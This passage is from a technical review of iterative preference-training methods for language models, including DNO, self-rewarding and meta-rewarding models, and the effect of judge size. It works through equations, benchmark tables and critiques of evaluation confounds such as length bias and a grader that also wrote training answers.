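The loss is lowest when $\Delta_\theta=\Delta_t$. Suppose two answers have win rates of 0.7 and 0.4, and $\eta=0.1$. The target is then $\sigma(0.3)\approx0.57$, and the student reaches it when the first answer's log-probability has risen by 3 more than the second's. This multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 20. DPO would set the target for the same pair at 1, which no finite change in log-probabilities can reach.

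The equation holds for every pair of answers, whoever wrote them, so developers can include a teacher's answers without changing the target. However, the loss needs each answer's win rate, which Zhang and colleagues describe as hard to estimate accurately and potentially expensive. Their method, INPO, avoids estimating win rates but cannot use a teacher's answers, because the current student must write both answers in each pair.

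### What an exact step guarantees

The previous section showed that an exact update never loses to the student it started from. Rosset and colleagues also give a minimum for the size of the win:

$$P(\pi_{t+1}\succ\pi_t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

In the earlier example with circular preferences, the first update moved the student from equal probabilities to about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). The new student's win rate against the old one is guaranteed by the formula to be at least 51.2%, and is actually 52.4%.

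Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but it means only that the judge prefers each student to the one before. The students in that example improved in this sense at every update and still cycled. Tsai and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not imply that benchmark scores rise at every iteration or that the student overtakes a fixed teacher. DNO's convergence to the Nash equilibrium, like SPO's, holds only for the average of all the students.

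A trained student only approximates the exact update. Rosset and colleagues bound the error by

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{t+1},\pi^{\text{exact}}_{t+1})^2\big]\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{C_t\,R^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}\right).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of answers. $N$ is the number of training pairs, $R$ limits how far any log-probability may move, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student can choose from, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. $C_t$ is large when the training pairs provide little information about the answers that the new student would write. The bound shrinks as $1/N$, but it assumes that the student can represent the exact update, and it is useful only if $C_t$ is small. Rosset and colleagues argue that sampling from the current student helps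 keep $C_t$ small, because one round of fine-tuning does not change a model's answers much.

### Where the practical version loses the guarantees

Computing exact win rates would take a huge number of comparisons, so Rosset and colleagues instead trained a version that uses the ordinary DPO loss on selected pairs, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the guarantees do not apply to this procedure because of several of its steps.

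**Targets.** DPO treats the preferred answer as certain to win, but DNO's target is never above $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$ because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Rosset and colleagues move the target closer to 1 by multiplying both the win rates and $\eta$ by a constant $c$. The exact update stays the same because it depends only on their ratio. With $c=10$, the target in the example rises from 0.57 to 0.95. The coefficient in the loss also grows tenfold, which in theory requires more data. They therefore train only on pairs with a wide gap in quality, which lets them use a smaller $c$.

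This argument does not fit the settings in either study. The scaled coefficient takes the place of DPO's $\beta$, which was 0.05 or 0.1 in the original runs and 0.1 in the later ones. A target of 0.95 requires a scaled gap of about 3. With a coefficient of 0.1, the exact update would widen the gap in log-probability by about 30, multiplying the odds by about ten trillion. As with SPPO, the learning rate and the single pass over the data must determine how far the student moves.

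The judge gives each answer a whole number of points rather than estimating win rates, and nobody has measured what win rate a two-point lead represents. Rosset and colleagues regard side-by-side scoring as a best-effort version of a general preference function. But the six scores for a prompt always put the answers in a consistent order, allowing for ties, so the training data for any single prompt contain none of the cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) that motivated the game.

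The equilibrium result applies to the average of all students, but the practical version returns the student that does best on validation data. Neither study tested the average.

### One iteration

Rosset and colleagues split the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and used one part per iteration. They collected GPT-4 Turbo's answers to all the prompts in advance. Each iteration had five steps.

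1. *Sample.* The current student writes five answers to each prompt.
2. *Score.* GPT-4 Turbo reads the five answers and its own earlier answer side by side and gives each up to six points. An answer earns one point each for having the form of an answer, being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, getting nearly everything right, being entirely correct and well organised, and being concise and expert. A separate program rejects student answers that repeat themselves.
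3. *Select pairs.* A preferred answer must have at least 5 points. The rejected answer must have at least two points fewer, or one point fewer if the student wrote the preferred answer.
4. *Replay.* Add some pairs from earlier iterations, up to 30% of the previous iteration's pairs and 15% of those from the one before.
5. *Update.* Train with the DPO loss for at most one pass over the new pairs.

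The margin is smaller for the student because the teacher's answers rarely score below 5. The maximum score is 6, so a student's answer can beat a 5 by only one point. Requiring a two-point margin would exclude almost every pair in which the student beats the teacher.

Replayed pairs keep their old answers and labels. Rosset and colleagues include them so that the student does not return to bad behaviors that earlier training removed. Replay may be necessary because the reference policy changes. Each iteration measures change only from the latest student, so the replayed pairs are the only training signal that involves earlier students.

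### Which pairs the rule selects

Suppose the student's five answers to a prompt score 3, 4, 5, 2 and 6, and the teacher's answer scores 5. The answers that qualify as preferred are the teacher's and the student's two highest-scoring ones.

- The student's 6 beats the student's other four answers and the teacher's, which gives five pairs.
- The student's 5 beats the 3, the 4 and the 2, which gives three pairs. It ties with the teacher's answer.
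- The teacher's 5 beats the 3 and the 2, which gives two pairs. Its lead over the 4 is only one point, and the teacher needs two.

The table compares this rule with two simpler ones that Rosset and colleagues tested. One follows SPIN and always prefers the teacher's answer. The other, DNO-Restrictive, accepts a pair only if the teacher's answer wins by the required margin.

| Rule | Student over student | Student over teacher | Teacher over student | Total |
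|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Teacher always wins | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Teacher wins only if rated higher | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the five pairs under the SPIN rule contradicts the judge by ranking the teacher's answer, which scored 5, above a student answer that scored 6. Another pairs two answers with equal scores. The restrictive rule avoids both mistakes but discards the student's best answer, which is the preferred answer in half of DNO's ten pairs. Only two of those ten pairs train the student to imitate the teacher.

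The smaller margin also matters among the student's own answers. Tsai and colleagues apply it only when the student's answer beats the teacher's. In the example, this removes the pairs 6 over 5 and 5 over 4 and leaves eight.

### The 2024 results

The student was Orca-2.5, which is Mistral-7B after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. Rosset and colleagues trained it in several ways on the same prompts.

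| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0 | 10.8 | 6.88 |
| SFT on preferred answers, 4 epochs | 8.0 | 11.6 | 6.92 |
| Offline DPO, 4 epochs | 18.2 | 19.5 | 7.38 |
| SPIN rule, 3 iterations | 16.1 | 16.2 | 7.55 |
| Restrictive rule, 3 iterations | 19.2 | 21.6 | 7.46 |
| DNO, 3 iterations | 25.0 | 22.6 | 7.48 |
| DNO's pairs, shuffled, 1 epoch | 18.3 | 18.6 | 7.70 |

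SFT on good answers barely helped, while every method that also used rejected answers more than doubled the raw win rate. Choosing pairs with a clear difference in score also helped. In a separate test of offline DPO, training on the 42,000 pairs in which the preferred answer scored at least one point higher out of ten gave a win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for all 63,000 pairs.

The shuffled run resembles a test by Tang and colleagues in which shuffling the pairs from an online run removed most of its advantage. The student trained on pairs from all three iterations in random order, and its raw win rate was about the same as offline DPO's. This run scored highest on MT-Bench, but Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions.

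They also conclude that learning from comparisons the student wins against the teacher is essential. The raw win rates support this, since DNO leads the restrictive rule by almost six points, but the length-controlled lead is only one point. DNO also produced more data, with about 214,000 new pairs over three iterations compared with 70,000 for the restrictive rule. Most of the extra pairs came from comparisons between two student answers or from student wins over the teacher, so the effect of those wins cannot be separated from that of having more data.

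Imitation of the teacher became a smaller part of the training as the student improved:

| New pairs for | Teacher over student | Student over teacher | Student over student | Mean score, student / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 | 3.46 / 4.99 |
| Iteration 2 | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 | 4.61 / 4.62 |
| Iteration 3 | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 | 5.25 / 4.59 |

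In the last iteration, a student answer was preferred to the teacher's in 64% of the new pairs. This figure overstates how often the student won, because each prompt has five student answers and only one from the teacher, and a student answer needs a smaller lead to be preferred. On average, 1.9 of the student's five answers beat the teacher's, and the best of the five did so on 43.6% of the prompts. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is also the opponent, the finished student won a quarter of its comparisons.

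The teacher's mean score fell from 4.99 to 4.59 although its answers were fixed before training began. Rosset and colleagues do not know whether the drop is harmless. The prompts changed from one iteration to the next and may have become harder. The judge may also score an answer lower when the answers beside it are better, in which case a 5 in the last iteration would indicate a better answer than a 5 in the first.

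### Ten times the data

Rosset and colleagues also ran DNO for six iterations on about 600,000 prompts from several public datasets, roughly 100,000 per iteration.

| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 7.0 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 34.4 |
| Length-controlled | 10.8 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 32.1 | 33.1 |

This run produced the paper's headline result, a gain of 26 points from 7% to 33%. The 7% is a raw win rate, but the 33% is length-controlled. The gain is 27.4 points if both are raw and 22.3 if both are length-controlled.

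After three iterations, the large run was about level with the small one, although it had used five times as many prompts. It was 1.8 points ahead on the raw win rate and 0.8 points behind on the length-controlled one. Its final lead came from the later iterations. Rosset and colleagues suspect that the number of iterations matters more than the number of prompts in each, but they did not test this properly, and the two runs also used different mixtures of prompts. More iterations also carry a risk. Each one builds on the last, so if the judging goes wrong, developers have to return to the iteration where the error began and repeat everything after it.

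After six iterations, the student still lost about two thirds of its comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Its final MT-Bench score was 6.97, almost the same as its starting score.

### An independent re-implementation

The original results come from one base model and one judge. In 2026, Tsai and colleagues at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, published what they believe is the first independent re-implementation. They ran all the experiments in the second half of 2024. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 as students, and GPT-4o both scored the answers and wrote the teacher's answers. To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

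The table gives AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Model | Length-controlled, vs GPT-4o | Raw, vs GPT-4o | Length-controlled, vs GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, start | 31.7 | 35.5 | 49.6 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 | 37.6 | 66.4 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 61.4 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 41.6 | 44.7 | 64.9 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 70.2 |
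| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 41.4 | 39.9 | 55.2 |
| Mistral 7B, start | 6.8 | 5.5 | 18.4 |
| Offline DPO | 7.1 | 5.9 | 23.3 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 33.6 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 38.7 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 38.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 23.1 | 18.8 | 41.8 |

DNO therefore works on models other than the one it was designed on. Against GPT-4o, both students improved at every iteration. With larger open-weight models as judges, the two students kept 62% and 82% of their gains. On Llama, however, offline DPO beat DNO's first two iterations on length-controlled win rate against the older GPT-4.

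The tuned Llama 8B model scored higher than Llama 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. Tsai and colleagues warn that such a result does not by itself show that an algorithm is better, because another method, SimPO, had already lifted an earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama above the 70-billion-parameter version on the public leaderboard. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the training data, graded the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. In the main runs, it wrote the preferred answer in 23% to 67% of each iteration's new pairs. Part of the measured gain may come from GPT-4o favoring answers that resemble its own. Switching to the older opponent doesn't remove this problem, because GPT-4o is still the grader. The original study had the same weakness, with GPT-4 Turbo in all four roles.

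The training data changed much as it did in 2024. Llama's average score rose from 3.28 to 4.43 and then to about 4.5, while the score of the fixed teacher answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26. By the third iteration, Llama was ahead on the judge's rubric, and its answer was the preferred one in 7,602 of the new pairs, compared with 6,057 for the teacher's. Mistral's average stayed below the teacher's throughout. On AlpacaEval, the final Llama model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one, a difference too small to tell the two apart.

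Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DNO did not help. Llama ended with a win rate of 44.9% instead of 45.3%, and Mistral with 12.6% instead of 18.4%. The fine-tuning data may be the reason, since they came from 2023 models, many of them weaker than the students, and three epochs of SFT alone had already lowered Mistral's win rate.

The poor results mentioned earlier were 31.3% for SPPO and 29.9% for online DPO, both slightly below Llama's starting score. Switching between two learning rates was enough to change win rates against the older GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, so a poorly tuned baseline is weak evidence of how well a method works.

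### Removing one part at a time

The 2024 study never ran DNO without the teacher's answers, so its results don't show how much those answers contributed. Tsai and colleagues ran DNO without them, using Llama, and also tested the selection rule and the replay of earlier pairs. The run without replay started from a supervised fine-tuned model, so the table also includes a run with replay that started from the same model.

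| Version | Length-controlled, vs GPT-4o | Raw, vs GPT-4o | Length-controlled, vs GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNO | 43.9 | 41.8 | 69.5 |
| Without the teacher's answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 55.4 |
| Teacher always wins | 35.2 | 42.0 | 50.3 |
| Teacher wins only if rated higher | 38.0 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Full DNO after SFT | 44.9 | 45.1 | 69.0 |
| Without replay, after SFT | 35.0 | 41.6 | 50.1 |

Comparing full DNO with the run that left out the teacher's answers comes closest to separating the judge's contribution from the teacher's. Both runs began with the same Llama model, which scored 31.7% length-controlled and 35.5% raw. Full DNO gained 12.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 6.3 on the raw measure. The student that trained only on its own answers gained 5.3 and 5.4 points. The teacher's answers therefore account for more than half of the length-controlled gain and about a seventh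 of the raw gain.

The length correction is questionable here. It raised the full run's score by two points, even though that run wrote the longest answers in this comparison. It lowered the score of the run without replay, which wrote the shortest answers, by more than six. A few runaway answers may be the cause. The correction divides length differences by their standard deviation, and a few extremely long answers inflate the standard deviation and make ordinary differences look negligible. If the runaway answers also tend to lose, the regression can treat length as a disadvantage. Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the correction works for answers this long.

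On the length-controlled measure, the selection rules rank in the same order as in 2024, with the full rule first and the SPIN rule last. On raw win rate, the SPIN rule does as well as the full rule. The evidence for letting the student beat the teacher therefore comes from the length-controlled results in this study and from raw win rates in the original one.

Replay has somewhat better support. Compared with the matching run from the same fine-tuned model, leaving it out lowered the length-controlled score by 9.9 points and the raw score by 3.5, and both scores against the older GPT-4 also fell. Replay adds old pairs to the fresh ones without replacing any, so this result need not conflict with the evidence that fresh answers work best. Tsai and colleagues suggest that a student without replay returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised, though they examined only overall scores,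 not the answers. Replay also increases the number of updates, which could explain part of the effect.

Other settings, such as the number of samples per prompt, mattered less. The length-controlled win rate was 44.9% with one sample, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. The one-sample run used only 6,733 pairs, a tenth as many as the five-sample run, and every pair compared a student answer with the teacher's. Comparisons between the student's own answers therefore seem to add little once the teacher's answer is available.

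Raising the minimum lead from one point to five also made little difference, with scores between 36.6% and 39.0%. With a minimum of one point, there were 148,764 pairs and the student scored 36.6%. With a minimum of five, only 1,815 pairs remained, enough for 57 batches, but the student still scored 38.1%. In this setup, a very small number of clear comparisons apparently produced most of the gain.

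Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and scores seem to vary a good deal between similar runs. Three runs that used full DNO with five samples, a two-point lead and the same starting model scored 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest score came from the tests of the minimum lead, which used separate code and limited each iteration to 2,000 training steps. Still, the 7.6-point spread is about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers or changing the selection rule. Tsai and colleagues may also have chosen the learning rate using the same benchmark scores that they report, which adds to the uncertainty.

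### What it costs

Scoring all six answers in one request is much cheaper than comparing them two at a time, which would take 15 comparisons per prompt. Even so, judging was the largest expense that Rosset and colleagues reported for their big run. For each iteration of about 100,000 prompts, they paid roughly \$34,000 for GPT-4's scores and \$6,000 for computing time to sample the student's answers. The total for six iterations was about \$240,000, not counting training or the teacher's answers. Training was the cheapest step, taking 12 to 24 hours on 16 GPUs per iteration.

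Tsai and colleagues' three-iteration runs were much smaller. Each used four GPUs for 35 to 45 hours and made about 126,000 requests to GPT-4o, roughly two per prompt. One request produced the teacher's answer and the other scored all six answers, so a loop without the teacher's answers would need half as many requests.

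## How much the strength of the judge matters

Whether a strong judge is worth using depends on where the student's gains come from. A stronger model can supply answers to imitate, more accurate labels, or both. The student can also gain from its own samples, because some are better than others and even a mediocre judge usually picks the better one. Most studies change several of these sources at once.

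### The student as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) removed the stronger judge and had Llama 2 70B grade its own answers. Training began with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and 1,630 examples of judging. In each judging example, the model reads a prompt and an answer, writes a short justification and gives a score out of five. Open Assistant has human rankings of several answers to each prompt but no justifications, so an SFT model wrote them, and Yuan and colleagues kept only the examples whose scores agreed with the human rankings.

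Each later iteration had four steps.

1. *Write prompts.* Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stays fixed, writes new prompts modelled on the Open Assistant ones.
2. *Sample.* The student writes four answers to each prompt.
3. *Judge.* The same student grades every answer three times on a five-point rubric, and the average is the answer's score. (Rosset and colleagues later adapted this rubric for DNO.)
4. *Update.* The student trains with DPO on the highest-scoring answer against the lowest, skipping prompts where the scores tie.

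| Model | Judging accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 65.1% | – | 6.85 | 50.7 | – |
| Iteration 1 (SFT on answers and judging) | 78.7% | 9.9 | 6.78 | 60.3 | 1,092 |
| Iteration 2 (first DPO round) | 80.4% | 15.4 | 7.01 | 59.3 | 1,552 |
| Iteration 3 (second DPO round) | 81.7% | 20.4 | 7.25 | 57.7 | 2,552 |

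The win rate doubled in two DPO rounds with fewer than 11,000 pairs, all of which the student had labelled itself. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and these are raw win rates, which are biased towards longer answers. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts blind and ranked the iterations in the same order as GPT-4 did. But scores on GSM8K and several other tests with an answer key fell during the DPO rounds, and the AlpacaEval win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

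The paper claims that the student also became a better judge. Its judging accuracy, the share of answer pairs it put in the same order as the human ranking, rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of these came from the judging examples in the SFT stage, which depended on human rankings. The two rounds of self-judging added 3.0 points on a fairly small test set. The test answers were also human-written, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the model judged its own answers.

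The loop also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round of training should stop. The wording of the grading prompt affected accuracy more than either round of self-judging did. The first model in the table was 65.1% accurate with a five-point prompt that added up points, but only 26.6% accurate with one that described quality levels.

Self-rewarding rounds train the student to answer but not to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, in which the same model compares its own judgements. The model then trains on preference pairs of better and worse judgements, just as it does with answers. The method also needs explicit length control to stop answers from growing rapidly. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, it outperformed both Self-Rewarding and SPPO, and the model's judgements moved closer to those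 of people and of GPT-4. The paper describes this as improvement without additional human feedback, though Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions.

### When self-judging can work

The usual argument for self-judging is that judging is easier than writing. A short calculation gives a more exact condition. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the student writes a good one with probability $p$. When one answer in a pair is good and the other bad, the judge picks the good one with probability $a$. If the student draws two answers and keeps the one the judge picks, the chance of keeping a good answer changes by

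$$\underbrace{p^2+2p(1-p)a}_{\text{after selection}}-\;p\;=\;p(1-p)(2a-1).$$

The gain is positive whenever $a$ is above one half, so the judge only has to do better than chance at comparing pairs of the student's own answers. It does not have to write better answers than the student. With $p=0.3$, a judge that is right 65% of the time raises the share of good answers to 36.3%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time raises it to 42.6%. The 15-point increase in accuracy doubles the gain from the round.

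Over many rounds, whether the judge's errors are random or systematic matters as much as how many it makes. If the judge has an 80% chance of being right on every prompt, repeated selection pushes the share of good answers towards 100%. If it is always right on 80% of the prompts and always wrong on the rest, the student improves by the same amount in the first round but eventually gives bad answers to the remaining 20%. A model that judges its own work is probably closer to the second case, since a misconception that leads it to write a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer correct.

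*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a formal treatment of an extreme version, in which the student's reward for an answer is simply the answer's log-probability, $r_t(y)=\log\pi_t(y)$. Putting this reward into the exact update from the first section gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

Each round makes likely answers more likely. With $\beta=1$, if a student gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, three rounds raise the right answer's probability to 0.47, 0.61 and then 0.83. If instead a wrong answer starts at 0.4 and the right one at 0.3, three rounds lower the right answer's probability to 0.08. In both cases the student becomes more consistent without learning anything new. Yuan and colleagues' student graded answers against a written rubric, which can bring in knowledge that the answer's probability does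 not reflect. Still, their student improved on open-ended questions but not in mathematics, which is roughly what this kind of sharpening would produce.

The formula also suggests why self-judging should eventually stop improving the student. As the student improves, fewer pairs contain one good and one bad answer, and the remaining differences are harder to see, which moves $a$ towards one half. Yuan and colleagues also expect saturation, but they ran too few iterations to observe it.

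### Changing the size of the judge

Larger models are usually more accurate judges. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) measured how often PaLM 2 models of different sizes agreed with human preferences between summaries. The smallest, XS, agreed 62.7% of the time, S 73.8% and L 78.0%. Part of the difference may come from the smaller models' stronger tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. By the formula above, L's margin over chance is more than twice that of XS.

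Guo and colleagues' online DPO experiment used the same model family. Replacing PaLM 2-L with a judge no larger than the student lowered the average human rating of summaries from 3.95 to 3.41. Both runs used the same algorithm and source of answers, so the half-point difference is a fairly clean estimate of the benefit of better labels.

The most thorough test of judge size is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026), which used judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train the same 4-billion-parameter student to write stories. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the students trained with online DPO. A 32-billion-parameter reference judge labelled the smaller judges' training data and graded the finished students. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes treated as the better one, and it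 agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

The smaller judges were either *answer-only* judges, which learned by SFT to output only a verdict, or *thinking* judges, which learned by GRPO to reason before giving a verdict. The table gives each student's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, averaged over its five best checkpoints.

| Judge size | Student of an answer-only judge | Student of a thinking judge |
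|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,467 | about 1,330 |
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

The student kept improving as the judge grew larger than the student itself. The student trained with the 14B answer-only judge scored 163 points higher than the one trained with the 4B answer-only judge, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 72% of comparisons between the two. An 8-billion-parameter student with a 4B judge reached 1,645, about the same as the 4-billion-parameter student with the 14B judge. In this experiment, making the judge three and a half times as large helped about as much as doubling the size of the student.

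A judge's accuracy did not track its student's performance the way its size did. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did, yet their students had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A 4B thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy also produced a better student than a later version of the same judge, which had reached 82.3% after extra training. Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of human-written stories, but in the training loop the judge compares stories by a student that keeps changing. Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figures have the same problem. The relevant $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the student's current answers, which a fixed test set does not measure.

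The choice of grader weakens both findings. The grader supplied the labels for every judge, so a larger judge may lead to higher ratings because it copies the grader better, whether or not the stories improve. The grader was also an answer-only model, so it may have favoured students of answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from students of the two kinds of judge, and it chose the story from the answer-only judge's student in 42, close to an even split. They did not run this check on the effect of judge size. High ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best student began with the same line.

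SPPO achieved gains with a very small judge trained on human preferences, so a judge's usefulness depends on more than its parameter count.

### Open-weight judges instead of GPT-4o

Tsai and colleagues tested whether DNO needs a proprietary judge by replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the Llama student and with Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) for the Mistral student. How much of the gain the students kept depends heavily on the measure.

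| Share of the gain kept after three iterations | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled, vs GPT-4o | 62% | 82% |
| Raw, vs GPT-4o | 94% | 94% |
| Length-controlled, vs GPT-4 | 45% | 103% |
| Raw, vs GPT-4 | 77% | 106% |

On the raw measure against GPT-4o, the open-weight judges were almost as good as GPT-4o. Only the Llama student lost much on the other measures. GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, so some of that loss may reflect less resemblance to GPT-4o rather than worse answers.

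Tsai and colleagues also did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs. If GPT-4o wrote them, only the labels changed, but if the open-weight judge did, the answers changed too, and either change could explain the lost gain. Tsai and colleagues therefore claim only that the scoring step can run without a proprietary model.

The Llama run also suggests that a judge can train a student to score higher on a benchmark than the judge itself does. After three iterations, the 8B student scored higher than its 70B judge on three of the four win rates and 1.3 points lower on the other. The student's answers were about 70% longer, though, which helps on the raw measures.

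The student improved less steadily with Mistral Large 2 as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 16.4% after the first iteration and 16.3% after the third, whereas it rose at every iteration when GPT-4o was the judge. Mistral Large 2 formatted its scores less consistently, but Tsai and colleagues did not count how many prompts they lost because of this.

### A 7B model against a 70B model

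Rosset and colleagues make a bolder case for strong judges. Their 7-billion-parameter student reached a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 25.0%, against 20.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Self-Rewarding model. They attribute the difference at least partly to GPT-4 Turbo's better labels.

The two studies differ in too many ways to support that explanation. DNO's student trained on GPT-4 Turbo's answers as well as its labels. The students also started from different base models and had different fine-tuning beforehand. Rosset and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that both studies use UltraFeedback data, but Yuan and colleagues describe using Open Assistant examples and newly written prompts. Rosset and colleagues also count three iterations for each study, but the first Self-Rewarding iteration is ordinary SFT, so DNO's student had three rounds of preference training and the Self-Rewarding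 student had two.

The amount of data differed even more, with about 214,000 new pairs for DNO and fewer than 11,000 for Self-Rewarding. By Tsai and colleagues' approximate figures, DNO scored about 21% after its second iteration, nearly the same as Self-Rewarding after two DPO rounds. Nobody measured how accurately GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers on which Yuan and colleagues tested their model, so even the difference in accuracy between the judges is unknown.

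### The case for plain imitation

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback comes from using a stronger model for the feedback than for the demonstrations. In the common recipe of the time, the student first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage would therefore look useful even if preference training had no advantage over imitation.

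The test used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The standard recipe used 10% of the prompts for SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. For the remaining 90%, GPT-4 compared a GPT-3.5 answer with one from the student model, which then trained on these pairs with DPO. The alternative was SFT on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts. An early version of AlpacaEval scored the resulting models by comparing their answers with those of an older GPT-3 model.

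- After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, GPT-4's feedback improved most students substantially, often by more than 10 percentage points. Llama 7B was the main exception.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers, with no feedback at all, matched or beat the standard recipe on every base model.
- When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing to SFT alone.

Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave similar results. The design favoured training on feedback in one respect, because the same model with the same prompt labelled the training pairs and graded the benchmark. SFT still did as well or better, although its loss doesn't use the grader's preferences.

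Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulated choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the student to about the 80th percentile. Preference training on 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers also improves it, but even with perfect labels it ends up well below the teacher, because the pairs contain almost no answers as good as the teacher's. The simulation suggests that preference training should work better than imitation when the student's samples include answers better than the teacher's.

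Sharma and colleagues also question the premise that judging is easier than writing. That may hold for people, but earlier research found that language models often write better than they judge. Comparing can even take a model more computation than writing, since it has to read the prompt and both answers. They do not extend their conclusion to human feedback, where they consider the gains over SFT well documented.

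Sharma and colleagues tested only one round of preference training on stored pairs. The simulation leaves out loops that sample new answers each round, which can reach answers that were rare at the start. The feedback in the third condition also added little information. Every pair contained a GPT-4 answer and one from a weaker student, and GPT-4 presumably preferred its own answer nearly every time, so the DPO stage resembled one round of SPIN. They chose such pairs because pairs of two student answers had worked less well.

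Another of their experiments weakens the case for fresh samples. They swapped the training pairs of two students. Mistral 7B scored 68.5% with pairs containing Llama 7B's answers and 71.1% with its own, while Llama scored 47.6% with Mistral's answers and 45.0% with its own. The base model mattered far more than which model had written the answers.

### What the opposing results leave open

Rosset and colleagues' results contradict Sharma and colleagues' more directly than either paper mentions. Rosset and colleagues found that training their student to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers for four epochs barely raised its win rate, while offline DPO on pairs labelled by a GPT-4 model more than doubled it. If imitating a strong model were enough, imitation should have done about as well as DPO.

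Several differences could explain the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues started from base models that had never learned to follow instructions, which have the most to learn from imitation, while Rosset and colleagues' student had already been through SFT. The opponents also differed, and an old GPT-3 model is much easier to beat than GPT-4 Turbo. Rosset and colleagues used a tenth of the learning rate for SFT that they used in most of their other runs, which may have made imitation less effective.

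The test of DNO without the teacher's answers falls between the two positions. The student kept some of the gain with no answers to imitate, which is more than Sharma and colleagues' strongest results would suggest. But its final length-controlled score, 37.0%, was the same as that of offline DPO on UltraFeedback's stored answers and older labels, so it is hard to say what GPT-4o's labels on fresh samples added.

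Three further runs from the same Llama model would help to settle the matter, and nobody has published them:

- SFT on GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts, which would apply Sharma and colleagues' test to DNO. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this control.
- Offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first iteration, with as many updates as the full run. Tsai and colleagues propose this to find out whether repeated sampling adds anything to one round of good labels.
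- DNO with GPT-4o's answers kept in place and a weaker model scoring them. Only the labels would change, so the loss would measure the value of the stronger judge.

### Judges trained to judge

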